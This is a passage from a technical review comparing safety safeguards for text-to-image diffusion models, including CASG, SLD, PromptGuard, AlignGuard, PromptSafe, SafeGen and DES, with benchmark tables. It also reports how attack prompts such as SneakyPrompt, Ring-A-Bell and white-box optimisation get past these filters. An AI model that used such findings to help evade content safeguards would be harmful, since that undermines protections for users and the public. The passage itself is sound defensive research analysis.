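The merged list did worse than the matching one in all ten comparisons. The gap was 10 to 46 points for sexual prompts but only 1 to 8 for violent ones. It was smallest on the newest model. The experiment covered only these two categories, so we can't tell from it whether self-harm or hate behaves more like sexual content or violence.

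The wording of the stock list probably explains part of the asymmetry. Only a few of its 20 entries are about sex, while violence, suffering, harm, blood, weapons, brutality and cruelty all point in roughly the same direction, so a direction computed from the whole list is likely to be mostly about violence.

### How directions cancel

A small example shows how merging could weaken a safeguard. Let a and b be unit vectors pointing away from two harms, 120 degrees apart:

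a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.866)

The average of a and b is (0.25, 0.433). Its component along each of them is 0.25, so only a quarter of the push away from either harm remains. Using b alone on a picture with the first harm is worse, because b's component along a is −0.5, which moves the picture toward that harm.

Averaging weakens directions even when they don't oppose each other. Two perpendicular directions each keep half of their push, and seven perpendicular ones each keep a seventh. A developer could avoid that loss by adding the directions instead. If two directions are 120 degrees apart, adding them leaves only half of each push, and using a larger multiple to restore the rest would disturb the picture more. Two exactly opposite directions sum to zero, so scaling the sum has no effect.

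To check whether this describes SLD, Xiang and colleagues plotted the safety directions for different categories during denoising, reduced to three dimensions. The directions crossed or opposed one another in patterns that changed from step to step, but a three-dimensional plot can't establish the angles in the original space, which has thousands of dimensions. The researchers also computed a "retention ratio" for each category, which equals the cosine between the merged direction and that category's own. On sexual prompts, the ratio was notably low for the sexual category. This supports their account, but a cosine measures how closely two directions agree, not how much of the push remains. In the example above, the cosine would be 0.5, although only a quarter of the push remains.

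SLD encodes one long phrase rather than averaging seven directions. Cancellation is still a reasonable model of the problem, but part of the loss could come from the encoder giving little weight to two sexual words in a list of 20.

### CASG: one category at each step

Xiang and colleagues' remedy is Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), a form of routing that can be added to either SLD or SAFREE. CASG splits the keyword list into its seven categories and uses only one at a time.

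In the SLD version, the network makes a separate noise prediction for each category hᵢ at every denoising step. Subtracting the unconditional prediction gives a direction toward that harm, gᵢ = ε(z, hᵢ) − ε(z). The same subtraction for the user's prompt gives gₚ, the direction in which the prompt is taking the picture. CASG then computes the cosine between them:

cos θᵢ = (gᵢ · gₚ) / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖gₚ‖)

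At each step, SLD uses only the keywords of the category with the largest cosine. If the cosines were 0.30 for sexual content, 0.12 for violence and −0.05 for hate, SLD would steer away from sexual content only. It could switch to violence a few steps later if violence then had the largest cosine.

For each category, the SAFREE version of CASG removes the part of the prompt's text vector p that lies in the category's unsafe subspace and measures the length of the remainder, ‖(I − Pᵢ)p‖. A short remainder means that much of the prompt lay in the subspace, so CASG picks the category with the shortest remainder. Since the text vector doesn't change during denoising, this version in effect chooses only once. It may also favour categories with longer keyword lists, because a larger subspace tends to leave a shorter remainder.

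Xiang and colleagues tested both versions on I2P and three other collections: 3,443 prompts from T2VSafetyBench, 904 user-written prompts from Unsafe Diffusion, and 1,000 prompts from CoProV2 that a language model wrote. They counted a picture as harmful if either NudeNet or Q16 flagged it. They also tried having a language model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or the safety classifier QwenGuard, read the prompt and choose SLD's category before generation started.

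| Harmful rate (%) | I2P | T2VSafetyBench | Unsafe Diffusion | CoProV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 42.2 | 58.3 | 52.3 | 28.2 |
| SLD, all categories | 12.7 | 25.2 | 15.7 | 7.1 |
| SLD, GPT-4o chooses once | 11.6 | 12.3 | 20.1 | – |
| SLD, QwenGuard chooses once | 14.0 | 21.1 | 23.3 | – |
| SLD with CASG | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 3.9 |
| SAFREE, all categories | 20.0 | 41.5 | 24.2 | 14.2 |
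| SAFREE with CASG | 18.9 | 37.5 | 17.5 | 11.8 |

CASG improved both safeguards on all four collections, and it still improved them when the researchers raised the guidance weight from 7.5 to 10. SLD with CASG had the lowest harmful rate of all the methods they compared. Its rate was 14.2 points lower than AlignGuard's on T2VSafetyBench, but only 0.3 points lower on CoProV2. AlignGuard is a trained general-purpose safeguard that the paper lists under its earlier name, SafetyDPO.

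Unsafe Diffusion has a political category and T2VSafetyBench has one for public figures. The stock keywords don't cover either category, and neither classifier is built to recognise politicians, so those parts of the scores are weak evidence about political images.

The researchers say the language models did worse because they misread ambiguous prompts and cannot change their choice during generation. But on T2VSafetyBench, GPT-4o's single choice achieved 12.9 of the 15.4 points that CASG gained over plain SLD. Most of the benefit there seems to come from using one category, and switching between steps may add only a little. On Unsafe Diffusion, GPT-4o made SLD worse, possibly because some of those prompts fit none of the seven categories. Keeping CASG's first choice for the rest of the generation would separate the researchers' two explanations, but the published comparisons don't include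 that test.

Better keywords also close some of the gap between plain SLD and CASG. When Xiang and colleagues replaced the stock keywords with synonyms, SLD's harmful rate on T2VSafetyBench fell from 25.2% to 14.8%, and CASG's advantage shrank from 15.4 points to 4.2. The 15.4-point advantage in the abstract is therefore over SLD with a rather poor keyword list. Synonyms changed CASG's rate less, from 9.8% to 10.6%, but more abstract keywords raised it to 18.9%.

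### Why stock SLD looks better on I2P

Stock SLD left 48.8% of the sexual prompts harmful in the keyword experiment but only 12.7% of the images on I2P. Sexual content is only one of the seven harms I2P covers, but that explains only part of the gap. The appendix to *When Safety Collides* reports that CASG cut SLD's rate on I2P's sexual prompts by 61.2%, to 6.1%, so stock SLD's rate there must have been about 15.7%, still far below 48.8%.

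The prompts must account for most of the remaining difference, since the detector doesn't explain it. In both tests, NudeNet flagged a picture if it found any exposed body part with a probability above 0.5, and on I2P, Q16 could flag it as well. Few I2P prompts contain toxic language, whereas the other 500 come from a benchmark with pornography categories. A weakened safety direction may be enough to prevent nudity when a prompt only loosely suggests it, but not when the prompt explicitly describes it.

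The choice of detector affects comparisons between papers. Schramowski and colleagues reported 6% for I2P's sexual prompts at the same Max setting, but their nudity check counted only exposed genitalia. For self-harm, where the definition of nudity matters less, the results agree closely. Schramowski and colleagues found 7%, and Xiang and colleagues' figures imply 7.9%. *DiSCO* (2026), which tests a prompt-optimising safeguard added to older ones, reports 8.0% for SLD at Max.

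Sexual content also accounts for most of CASG's benefit on I2P. By the same calculation from the appendix, CASG lowered the harmful rate by about 9.6 points for sexual prompts, by 1.5 to 3 points for hate, violence, self-harm, shocking images and illegal activity, and by 0.1 points for harassment. Merging all the categories makes SLD less effective, but only slightly on ordinary prompts outside the sexual category.

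### A test that counts ruined pictures

Kil and colleagues, whose average for SLD rose slightly when it covered all seven I2P harms, provide a useful check because they count a picture as safe only if it still shows its subject. With the merged list, the share of safe pictures fell from 86.7% to 78.3% for sexual content and from 68.3% to 61.7% for violence, as Xiang and colleagues would predict. But it rose from 5.0% to 23.3% for self-harm, from 26.7% to 43.3% for shocking content and from 18.3% to 36.7% for harassment. Each category had 60 prompts, so the two losses amount to four or five pictures each and the three gains to ten or eleven.

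A likely reason is that a concentrated push at the Max setting destroys some pictures, and merging softens the push. Kil and colleagues found that NudeNet and Q16, the two classifiers used to judge CASG, often classify meaningless noise as safe. They can therefore count pictures ruined by a stronger push as safe. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that CASG can change the content of pictures from harmful prompts and consider this acceptable when the request is malicious. That is reasonable for an explicit request for pornography, but less so for I2P, where many users probably wanted something harmless.

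On harmless prompts, CASG does no measurable damage beyond what SLD already does. For 1,000 ordinary photo captions, the CLIP score was 29.4 with CASG, 29.2 with plain SLD and 31.4 without a safeguard. However, CASG has no minimum threshold for steering. It always steers away from the harm with the largest of the seven cosines, even when the prompt asks for a wooden bench.

Kil and colleagues' own safeguard uses a similar cosine, but it turns on only when the cosine passes a threshold, and then stays on. Removing that condition lowered their average safety rate by almost ten points and made the images match the prompt less well. CASG might benefit from the same condition. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) similarly criticizes fixed-strength guidance, which can distort harmless details and still be too weak against attack prompts. The paper proposes adjusting the strength at each step according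 to how strongly the unwanted concept is present.

### Prompts with several harms

Choosing one category is risky when a prompt contains two. If someone asks for a naked person being stabbed and violence has the larger cosine, CASG steers away only from violence at that step. The keyword experiment gives a rough idea of the consequences. With violence keywords alone, 59.4% of sexual prompts still produced harmful images, as did 26.4% of violent prompts with sexual keywords alone.

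CASG may partly correct itself. Once it has suppressed the violence, nudity could have the largest cosine in later steps, and SLD's momentum would carry over some of the earlier correction. But if CASG switches to nudity late, it has to remove content that is already in the image. I2P prompts can belong to more than one category, but Xiang and colleagues don't report separate results for such prompts, so it is unknown how often CASG fails to correct itself.

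Park and colleagues argue for routing to several categories, as their safeguard CALM does. When they tested CASG on the Ring-A-Bell attack prompts, the harmful rate was 48.1% with SLD and 72.2% with SAFREE, although SAFREE alone had a rate of 27.8% in their main comparison. These prompts concern only nudity, so the result doesn't show how CASG handles mixed requests. It may mean that attack wording makes the category test choose the wrong category, in which case steering away from only one category is a weakness.

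CASG uses the same keyword prediction to detect a harm and to correct it, so keywords that fail to detect a harm will probably also fail to correct it. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) criticises existing safety guidance on these grounds and proposes separating detection from correction.

Kil and colleagues choose which harm to steer away from in each region of the image. Every category that passes its threshold stays active, and each location in the latent is assigned to the active category that matches it best. One part of the picture can move away from nudity while another moves away from blood, and the two corrections can't cancel because they never overlap. The average safety rate was nearly the same for one harm at a time (73.6%) as for all seven together (73.1%), though the rate for sexual content fell from 98.3% to 88.3% and the rate for illegal activity rose from 46.7% to 65.0%.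 This is the best evidence so far that safety guidance can cover several harms without much loss, but it too comes from prompts sorted by single categories, and two harms in the same place would still compete.

### The cost in time

Plain SLD needs three noise predictions per step. CASG needs one for the user's prompt, one without a prompt and one for each category, so seven categories require nine. On an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, Xiang and colleagues measured 4.0 seconds per image for SLD and 10.3 seconds with CASG, or roughly one extra second per category. At that rate, the fourteen subcategories of T2I-RiskyPrompt would take about 17 seconds per image. The SAFREE version needs no extra noise predictions, and its time rose only from 3.9 to 3.98 seconds, but it gained much less on most of the benchmarks.

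## Training one safeguard for all harms or one for each

CASG adds about a second to every image for each harm category it covers. A trained safeguard can avoid that delay, because the developer does most of the work once, before anyone generates a picture. The developer can train a single safeguard on every harm, or train one for each harm and combine them. PromptGuard, AlignGuard and PromptSafe all use the second approach, but only the AlignGuard paper directly compares it with the first.

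### How PromptGuard learns a soft prompt

Each of PromptGuard's soft prompts is a made-up token in the text encoder's vocabulary. It consists of 768 numbers, the only part of Stable Diffusion that changes during training.

Yuan and colleagues trained the soft prompts on pairs of unsafe and safe pictures. They gathered 789 unsafe prompts, nearly half of them from GPT-4o mini, and generated pictures from them. They then made safe versions with SDEdit, which adds noise to a picture and denoises it under a different prompt. This changes the content but keeps most of the layout. For sexual pictures, the new prompt was always "Fully dressed person, safe for work". For the other three categories, GPT-4o rewrote each prompt. The researchers checked the pairs by hand and added 200 harmless prompts about subjects such as food, animals and landscapes.

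The training uses two losses, one for harmless pictures and one for unsafe pairs. Let E(x) be the network's error when it predicts the noise in picture x with the soft prompt attached to the text. (The printed formulas show plain differences between predicted and actual noise, but they only make sense as a measure of error.)

harmless picture: L = E(harmless)

unsafe pair: L = (1 − λ) · E(edited) − λ · E(original)

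The first loss keeps ordinary pictures intact. The second loss falls when the network gets better at denoising the edited picture or worse at denoising the unsafe one. With λ = 0.6 and errors of 0.20 on the edited picture and 0.10 on the unsafe one, the second loss is 0.4 × 0.20 − 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.02. If training changes the errors to 0.12 and 0.15, it drops to −0.042.

The second loss does not limit how bad the network may become at generating the unsafe picture, so a high λ can also damage other pictures. For sexual content, λ = 0.7 gave the lowest harmful rate of the seven values tested, but it reduced the CLIP score on harmless prompts from 26.52 without a safeguard to 23.84.

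At inference, PromptGuard appends the four soft prompts, one after another, to the user's prompt. The table compares this combination with SLD at its Max setting. The last row gives the lowest rate that each category's own soft prompt achieved across the seven values of λ, with 1,000 training steps.

| Harmful rate (%) | Sexual | Violent | Political | Disturbing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
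| No safeguard | 71.17 | 30.00 | 36.17 | 19.50 | 39.21 |
| SLD, Max | 36.33 | 9.67 | 37.33 | 8.33 | 22.92 |
| PromptGuard, all four joined | 1.50 | 5.17 | 12.17 | 4.50 | 5.84 |
| Category's own soft prompt, best λ | 3.5 | 13.5 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 6.5 |

The joined soft prompts lowered the CLIP score only to 25.96 and barely increased the time per image. They also cut the harmful rate on the MMA-Diffusion attack prompts from 82.91% to 5.53%. PromptGuard's average was similar under a second image judge, at 6.18%, though the results for individual categories differed.

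The results on larger models are weaker. Yuan and colleagues trained new soft prompts for sexual content on SDXL and on DeepFloyd IF, a model with a T5 text encoder. The best settings reduced the rate of harmful images from 51% to 23.5% on SDXL and from 45% to 21.5% on DeepFloyd IF. They didn't test the other three harms or the joined version on these models.

### Does joining the soft prompts help?

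Yuan and colleagues conclude that the joined soft prompt is more reliable than most of the individual ones. It does better than the best individual prompts on sexual and violent content, but worse on political and disturbing content.

The two sets of figures may come from tests of different sizes. Every individual result is a multiple of 0.5%, which suggests 200 images per category, while the joined results are consistent with 600. Both tests could still have used the same test prompts, with one image per prompt for the individual results and three for the joined ones. At these sample sizes, the differences for sexual and disturbing content could be due to chance. The differences for violence and politics are probably real, but picking the best of seven settings after seeing the results makes the individual soft prompts look better than they are.

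The soft prompt that achieved 6.0% on political content also lowered the CLIP score on harmless prompts to 22.29. The settings that kept this score above 25 had harmful rates between 9.5% and 26.5% for political content, so the joined version's 12.17% is reasonable for how much it lowers the score. Joining may not be necessary for sexual content, because training a single soft prompt for 3,000 steps instead of 1,000 reduced the harmful rate to 2.5% with a CLIP score of 26.12. Violence is therefore the clearest case in which joining helped.

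Yuan and colleagues found a possible explanation when they also tested each soft prompt alone on all four categories. Each row of the table is one set of test prompts, and the middle columns show which soft prompt was attached.

| Harmful rate (%) | No safeguard | Sexual soft prompt | Violent soft prompt | Political soft prompt | Disturbing soft prompt | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual prompts | 71.2 | 12.0 | 21.5 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 1.5 |
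| Violent prompts | 30.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 | 25.3 | 22.2 | 5.2 |
| Political prompts | 36.2 | 33.2 | 30.3 | 12.5 | 35.2 | 12.2 |
| Disturbing prompts | 19.5 | 11.8 | 11.5 | 14.8 | 11.0 | 4.5 |

Each soft prompt reduced every category of harm to some extent, but the three trained on other categories barely reduced political content. Political content was also the only category in which joining the soft prompts did not help. The soft prompt for sexual content worked better on violent prompts than the one for violence did, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to a possible mismatch between the training and test data for violence.

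The four soft prompts seem to combine without much interference. On violent prompts, they individually leave 50%, 73%, 84% and 74% of the harmful pictures. If each works independently of the others, together they would leave about 23%, lowering the rate of harmful pictures from 30% to 6.9%. The measured rate was 5.2%. The same rough calculation predicts 1.5% for sexual content, 9.3% for political content and 3.0% for disturbing content, while the measured rates were 1.5%, 12.2% and 4.5%. This comparison assumes that the joined version used the same four soft prompts as the transfer experiment, which the paper doesn't specify.

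None of this shows that separate training is better than joint training. Yuan and colleagues argue against a single jointly trained soft prompt, but they report no test of one. A fair test would also need four vectors trained together on all the data, because the four separately trained vectors, once joined, have four times as many trainable numbers as a single soft prompt. They say that SafeGen, a rival method that changes the model's weights, performed poorly when trained on several categories together, but they give no figures for that version. They retrained SafeGen separately for each category.

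### AlignGuard: seven adapters merged into one

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested joint training in *AlignGuard*. Their safeguard changes the image network with LoRA adapters, which add the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, which has a million weights, a rank-4 adapter needs only 8,000 numbers. AlignGuard trains one rank-4 adapter, or "expert", for each of the seven I2P categories.

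The training data, CoProV2, started from 723 harmful concepts such as "homicide". A language model wrote unsafe prompts about each concept and a harmless version of each prompt, and Stable Diffusion generated a picture for every prompt. This gave 23,690 pairs, of which 15,690 were used for training.

The experts learn from these pairs through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method first developed for language models. It teaches a model to prefer one output over another. For each picture, let the gain be the amount by which the noise-prediction error has fallen since training began. The loss is

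L = −log σ(β · [gain(safe) − gain(unsafe)])

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant. Before training both gains are zero and the loss is 0.69. It approaches zero as the network comes to favour the safe picture, so there is less and less to gain from pushing further. PromptGuard's loss has no such brake.

AlignGuard applies this loss twice, once with the unsafe prompt and once with the harmless one, and the safe picture is the preferred output both times. The second application helps keep the model useful for harmless prompts, since the network might otherwise learn to ignore prompts in general. When Liu and colleagues replaced the matching safe picture with a black image, the share of harmful test images rose from 7% to 21%.

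Running seven experts side by side would be slow, so AlignGuard merges them with a procedure called Co-Merge:

1. Take 100 unsafe prompts, spread evenly over the categories, and run each one through the model with each expert in turn.
2. For each neuron in the adapter, note which expert produces the strongest activation on each prompt.
3. Count how often each expert wins at that neuron.
4. Copy the neuron from the most frequent winner into the merged adapter.

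If the violence expert wins a neuron on 45 prompts, the sexual expert on 30 and the other five on 25 combined, the merged adapter takes the violence expert's version of that neuron and discards the other six. Because the versions aren't averaged, opposing changes to a neuron can't cancel out. The procedure assumes that different harms depend mostly on different neurons.

### Merged experts against one adapter trained on everything

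Liu and colleagues compared the merged adapter with each expert alone and with a single adapter trained on all seven categories. The test used CoProV2 prompts and Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Harmful rate (%) | Hate | Harassment | Violence | Self-harm | Sexual | Shocking | Illegal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 49 | 48 | 54 | 59 | 54 | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Each category's own expert | 11 | 16 | 16 | 25 | 16 | 19 | 12 | 16 |
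| Hate expert on every category | 11 | 15 | 19 | 16 | 11 | 17 | 11 | 14 |
| One adapter trained on everything | 17 | 21 | 22 | 22 | 16 | 21 | 18 | 20 |
| Seven experts merged | 6 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 7 |

(The paper prints an average of 16% for the adapter trained on everything, but its seven entries average 20%.)

The merged adapter was clearly the best, and Liu and colleagues take this as evidence for specialised training. The rest of the table fits that explanation badly. The hate expert matched or beat each category's own expert on everything except violence, and it beat the self-harm expert by nine points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the categories share visual features such as blood. Much of what the experts learn applies to other harms too.

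Another odd result is that an adapter trained on all the data did worse than one trained only on hate. Conflict between the categories during training could explain this, but so could too little training. Each expert took 2,000 training steps, so the merged adapter drew on 14,000. The paper doesn't state how many steps the single adapter took. If it also took 2,000, it had to cover all seven categories of harm in the number of steps each expert spent on one.

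Lack of capacity is a less likely cause. The merged adapter is no larger than one expert, yet it reduced all seven harms to single figures. One small set of weights can therefore cover all seven, even if training on all of them together didn't produce it. This is encouraging for general-purpose safeguards, although the merged adapter came from category-specific training.

The merging method makes a large difference. Averaging the experts' weights left a harmful rate of 14%. TIES, a more elaborate method, left a rate of 9%, but it lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions to 28.85, compared with 32.32 for Co-Merge and 33.52 for the unprotected model. If the seven experts had learned unrelated changes, averaging would have left each change at about a seventh of its strength. But averaging still performed as well as the best single expert, which is another sign that the changes overlap.

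The size of these gaps is uncertain because the paper reports no repeated runs. When Liu and colleagues varied the amount of training data, the harmful rate was 10% with a tenth of the data, 17% with half and 7% with all of it. Training on half the data should not give a worse result than training on a tenth, so chance variation in training may change the rate by several points. The 13-point gap between merged and joint training is larger than that, but one run of each is weak evidence for a general rule.

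AlignGuard also worked on prompts from other sources and on a larger model. On I2P, it cut the harmful rate from 36% to 11% with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 31% to 8% with SDXL. However, its seven categories include neither copyright nor politics. PromptGuard's soft prompts for other harms transferred least to politics, so a safeguard trained jointly on political and other harms might face more conflict than AlignGuard's experiments suggest.

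### PromptSafe: a general gate over separate soft prompts

Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025) report an average harmful rate of 2.36% for *PromptSafe*, compared with 6.22% for PromptGuard in the same test. According to the implementation section, they trained one soft prompt per category and attached all four to the input, although the abstract describes a "universal soft prompt". Only the gate, which controls how strongly the prompts act, is general-purpose, so the result is not strong evidence for a single trained safeguard.

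PromptSafe needs no training pictures. GPT-4o rewrites each unsafe prompt as a safe one with a similar meaning, and Jing and colleagues kept the 572 pairs that passed checks for similarity and safety. During training, the image network starts from random noise and makes three predictions: one for the unsafe prompt, one for its safe rewrite, and one for the unsafe prompt with the soft prompt attached. The loss is

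L = max(0, ‖ε′ − ε_safe‖² − ‖ε′ − ε_unsafe‖² + M)

where ε′ is the prediction with the soft prompt attached and M is a margin. The loss reaches zero once ε′ is closer to the safe prediction than to the unsafe one by at least M. A second loss keeps the soft prompt from changing the predictions for the safe rewrites.

The gate is a small classifier on top of CLIP. It gives each prompt a toxicity score γ between 0 and 1, and PromptSafe multiplies the soft-prompt vectors by that score, so a score of 0.05 reduces them to 5% of their full size. In the published test, the gate correctly classified 99% of malicious prompts and 93% of harmless ones.

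| Harmful rate (%) | Sexual | Violent | Political | Disturbing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 72.64 | 28.30 | 32.84 | 18.91 | 38.19 |
| PromptGuard | 1.99 | 6.47 | 10.95 | 5.47 | 6.22 |
| PromptSafe | 1.99 | 0.99 | 4.48 | 1.99 | 2.36 |

PromptGuard's average is close to the 5.84% its developers reported, which makes both results more credible. PromptSafe did better on three of the four harms, most of all on political content. Judging by the percentages, each category had about 200 images, so the political difference is roughly 9 images for PromptSafe against 22 for PromptGuard. PromptSafe also preserved harmless pictures better, with a CLIP score of 26.30 against PromptGuard's 25.75.

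The gate seems to make such strong soft prompts usable. In a test on sexual prompts, all four soft prompts with the gate gave a CLIP score of 26.34. Without the gate, the score fell to 22.55, far worse than PromptGuard's. Jing and colleagues don't explain why the harmful rate also rose without the gate, which is surprising because the gate can only weaken the soft prompts. Using one soft prompt with the gate preserved the prompt's meaning slightly better than using all four but gave much weaker protection. This agrees with PromptGuard's finding that soft prompts for other harms can help with sexual content.

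Using one gate for every category also makes all the protection depend on it. When Jing and colleagues attacked the gate with full knowledge of how it worked, its accuracy on malicious prompts fell to about 70% and the harmful rate rose from 6.25% to 11.00%. Harmless images got worse too, because the gate misclassified more harmless prompts as toxic and applied the soft prompts to them.

### An adapter for self-harm alone

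In a 2025 workshop paper, Kizitskyi and Turuta compared a general adapter with a category-specific one on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a newer model than the other studies used. They trained both adapters to move the vectors of harmful prompts toward those of safe prompts. The general adapter covered every category in their data, while the specific one altered only self-harm prompts. Without an adapter, 31% of attack prompts succeeded, compared with 16% with the general adapter and 8% with the specific one.

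The twofold difference may not be due to specialisation, because the two adapters appear to have been tested differently. The general adapter's score covers all categories, while the specific adapter's covers self-harm. Without the general adapter's rate on self-harm prompts, the difference could mean only that self-harm was the easier category. An automatic detector of "not safe for work" images scored the results, and the paper doesn't show how well it recognises self-harm. Kizitskyi and Turuta suggest running several specialised adapters together, but they trained only one.

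### Cost, new categories and control

| | PromptGuard | AlignGuard | PromptSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for each category | One token vector | One adapter | One token vector |
| Combination | Joined end to end | Merged into one adapter | Joined, with a shared gate |
| Extra time per image | Almost none | None | Almost none |
| Adding a harm | Train and append a vector | Train an expert and merge again | Train and attach a vector, and check the gate |
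| Dropping a harm | Leave out its vector | Merge again without its expert | Leave out its vector |

All three methods need far less computation to run than CASG, so the main burden comes before deployment. Each AlignGuard expert took about two hours to train on one graphics processor for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 18 hours for SDXL, or 14 and 126 hours for all seven. Soft prompts have far fewer parameters to train, and preparing the data is a large part of the work. Jing and colleagues measured 1,400 seconds and 1,096 megabytes of data for PromptGuard, compared with 12 seconds and 298 kilobytes for PromptSafe. Even 1,400 seconds is only about 23 minutes, so the difference would matter mainly to a developer who often adds categories.

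PromptGuard is the easiest to extend. When Yuan and colleagues added a fifth soft prompt for self-harm, the harmful rate on self-harm prompts fell from 14.5% to 10.3%, with a small loss in CLIP score. A developer can extend PromptSafe in the same way, but its gate has to detect the new harm, since a low toxicity score would switch off the new soft prompt along with the rest. AlignGuard's existing experts don't need retraining either, but adding a new expert replaces some neurons that came from the others, so the developer would have to test the old categories again.

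The designs also differ in how easily they can be removed. Anyone who runs an open model can leave out PromptGuard's or PromptSafe's soft prompts. Liu and colleagues recommend adding the merged adapter to the model's weights and publishing only the result, which makes the protection hard to undo without retraining.

Separate training gives a developer only imprecise control over which harms to block, because a safeguard trained on one category can also reduce others. A service for horror illustrators could keep the sexual soft prompt and drop the ones for violent and disturbing content. But the sexual soft prompt alone halved the rate of violent images and cut disturbing ones from 19.5% to 11.8%, so the illustrators would still lose many of the pictures they wanted. AlignGuard's hate expert has the same side effect. It cut sexual images from 54% to 11% without any training on the sexual category.

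## Defences built for sexual imagery, and how they fare on violence

Developers have built more dedicated safeguards for sexual imagery than for any other harm, and some remove nearly all nudity. Two of the strongest are SafeGen, which edits the image network so that the prompt's wording hardly matters, and Distorting Embedding Space (DES), which retrains the text encoder. Researchers have retrained both for violence, with opposite results.

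### Why nudity suits a dedicated safeguard

People can ask for a sexual picture in more ways than anyone could list. An adult film actor's name, for example, contains no sexual word but can still lead Stable Diffusion to produce nudity. The pictures vary much less than the requests. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) based their safeguard, *SafeGen*, on this difference, arguing that nudity has a very similar visual pattern from one image to the next.

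Nudity is also easy to measure. The detector NudeNet labels individual exposed body parts, so researchers can count how many a safeguard has removed. But NudeNet also reported 20 exposed parts in 1,500 pictures of people that Stable Diffusion generated from harmless prompts, and Li and colleagues attribute these to detection errors.

The goal is also easy to state for sexual imagery, because a safeguard can cover the body. One fixed prompt was enough to make safe versions of PromptGuard's sexual training images, but not of its images of other harms.

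However, nudity is only a proxy for sexual content. In a user study by Li and colleagues, participants still found many pictures sexually explicit after other safeguards had added clothing.

### How SafeGen works

SafeGen retrains only the self-attention layers of Stable Diffusion's image network. These layers link each part of the picture to every other part and receive no text, unlike the cross-attention layers, which bring in the prompt.

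The training data consists of 100 sets of three pictures: a nude image, the same image with the exposed areas automatically covered by a thick mosaic, and an ordinary photograph of people. The prompt stays blank throughout training, so the layers cannot learn to rely on particular words.

For nude pictures, SafeGen changes the network's training target from the added noise ε to

target = ε + (z_nude − z_mosaic)

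where z_nude and z_mosaic are the latents of the two versions. Suppose one element is 0.8 in the nude picture and 0.5 in the mosaic version, and the added noise is 0.3. Ignoring the scaling that diffusion models apply at each step, the noisy value is 1.1. An ordinary network predicts 0.3 and recovers 0.8. SafeGen's network learns to predict 0.6, which leaves the mosaic value of 0.5. A second loss, with nine times the weight, keeps the network's predictions accurate for the ordinary photographs.

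SafeGen presumably works because the unconditional prediction and the prediction that uses the prompt pass through the same self-attention layers, so the edit changes both. Li and colleagues describe the edit as a change to the unconditional prediction, but that can't be the full explanation. The guidance formula is equivalent to s · ε(z, c) − (s − 1) · ε(z), so at the usual weight of s = 7.5 the unconditional prediction has a negative coefficient. Shifting it alone toward the mosaic would push the picture away from the mosaic.

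On four sets of sexual prompts, SafeGen removed 92.7% to 99.4% of the exposed body parts that NudeNet found in Stable Diffusion 1.4's output. SLD at its Max setting removed 73.6% to 82.6%. SafeGen did best on captions of real pornographic images, where the count fell from 4,533 to 27. Harmless pictures changed little, and their CLIP score fell from 24.56 to 24.33.

The user study, with 82 adults, supports these results. Participants judged 0.07% of SafeGen's pictures from attack prompts to be explicit, compared with 22.35% for Stable Diffusion's standard image filter. They judged that SafeGen had wrongly censored fewer than 1.4% of 1,500 harmless pictures. SafeGen can censor nude sculptures, although adding such images to the harmless training set reduces the problem. Users who trigger the safeguard get a mosaic or a blur instead of a usable picture.

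SafeGen did less well in a later test by Yuan and colleagues. On prompts from SneakyPrompt, an automated attack that searches for wording that gets past safeguards, it cut the share of harmful pictures from 52.26% to 15.08%, a reduction of about 71%. Li and colleagues had reported that it removed 98.2% of exposed body parts on the same kind of prompt. The two measures are not directly comparable, but SafeGen's protection is clearly weaker on some tests than in its headline results.

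### How Distorting Embedding Space works

Ahn and Jung's *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (NeurIPS 2025) presents a method that changes how the text encoder represents sexual prompts and leaves the image network unchanged. The method learns from 6,911 pairs of sexual and harmless prompts and needs no images.

DES first chooses a target for each sexual prompt. It searches the harmless prompts for the one whose vector, s*, is least similar to that of the sexual prompt. Ahn and Jung found that even these vectors pointed slightly toward nudity, so they subtract a multiple of the vector n for the word "nudity":

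t = s* − α · n/‖n‖

In two dimensions, let n = (1, 0) and s* = (0.2, 1), which have a cosine similarity of about 0.20. With α = 0.5, the target becomes (−0.3, 1) and the similarity falls to about −0.29, so the target now points away from nudity.

Training then combines three losses. The first moves each sexual prompt's vector toward its target. The second keeps harmless prompts near their original vectors, with a weaker constraint on those already close to nudity. The third gives the word "nudity" the same meaning as a blank prompt. This third loss is meant to stop attacks such as Ring-A-Bell, which extract a concept from the encoder and search for prompts that contain it.

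DES cut the average harmful rate of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 78.04% to 0.52% across four sets of attack prompts. On the newer FLUX.1, it cut the rate from 56.38% to 8.86%. (This is the average of the four results in the paper, but the abstract gives 9.47%.) Training took 90 seconds for Stable Diffusion's encoder and hours for FLUX.1's larger T5 encoder. DES adds no time to image generation.

Attackers with full access to the model can still get past DES fairly often. When they optimised prompts against it, the most effective of four methods succeeded 18.31% of the time. Because DES uses distant targets, the picture may also have little to do with the request. In one of Ahn and Jung's examples, an attack prompt produced a painting of a fox. This is fine when the prompt is a deliberate attack, but less so when a user's harmless prompt happens to look sexual.

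### SafeGen retrained on violence

Yuan and colleagues tested SafeGen on four kinds of harmful images while evaluating PromptGuard. They scored the images with an image classifier and LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge safety.

| Harmful rate (%) | Sexual | Violent | Political | Disturbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard, image classifier | 71.17 | 30.00 | 36.17 | 19.50 |
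| SafeGen, image classifier | 2.20 | 30.83 | 33.00 | 20.33 |
| No safeguard, LlavaGuard | 72.17 | 43.67 | 21.83 | 16.17 |
| SafeGen, LlavaGuard | 11.50 | 41.50 | 18.83 | 11.67 |

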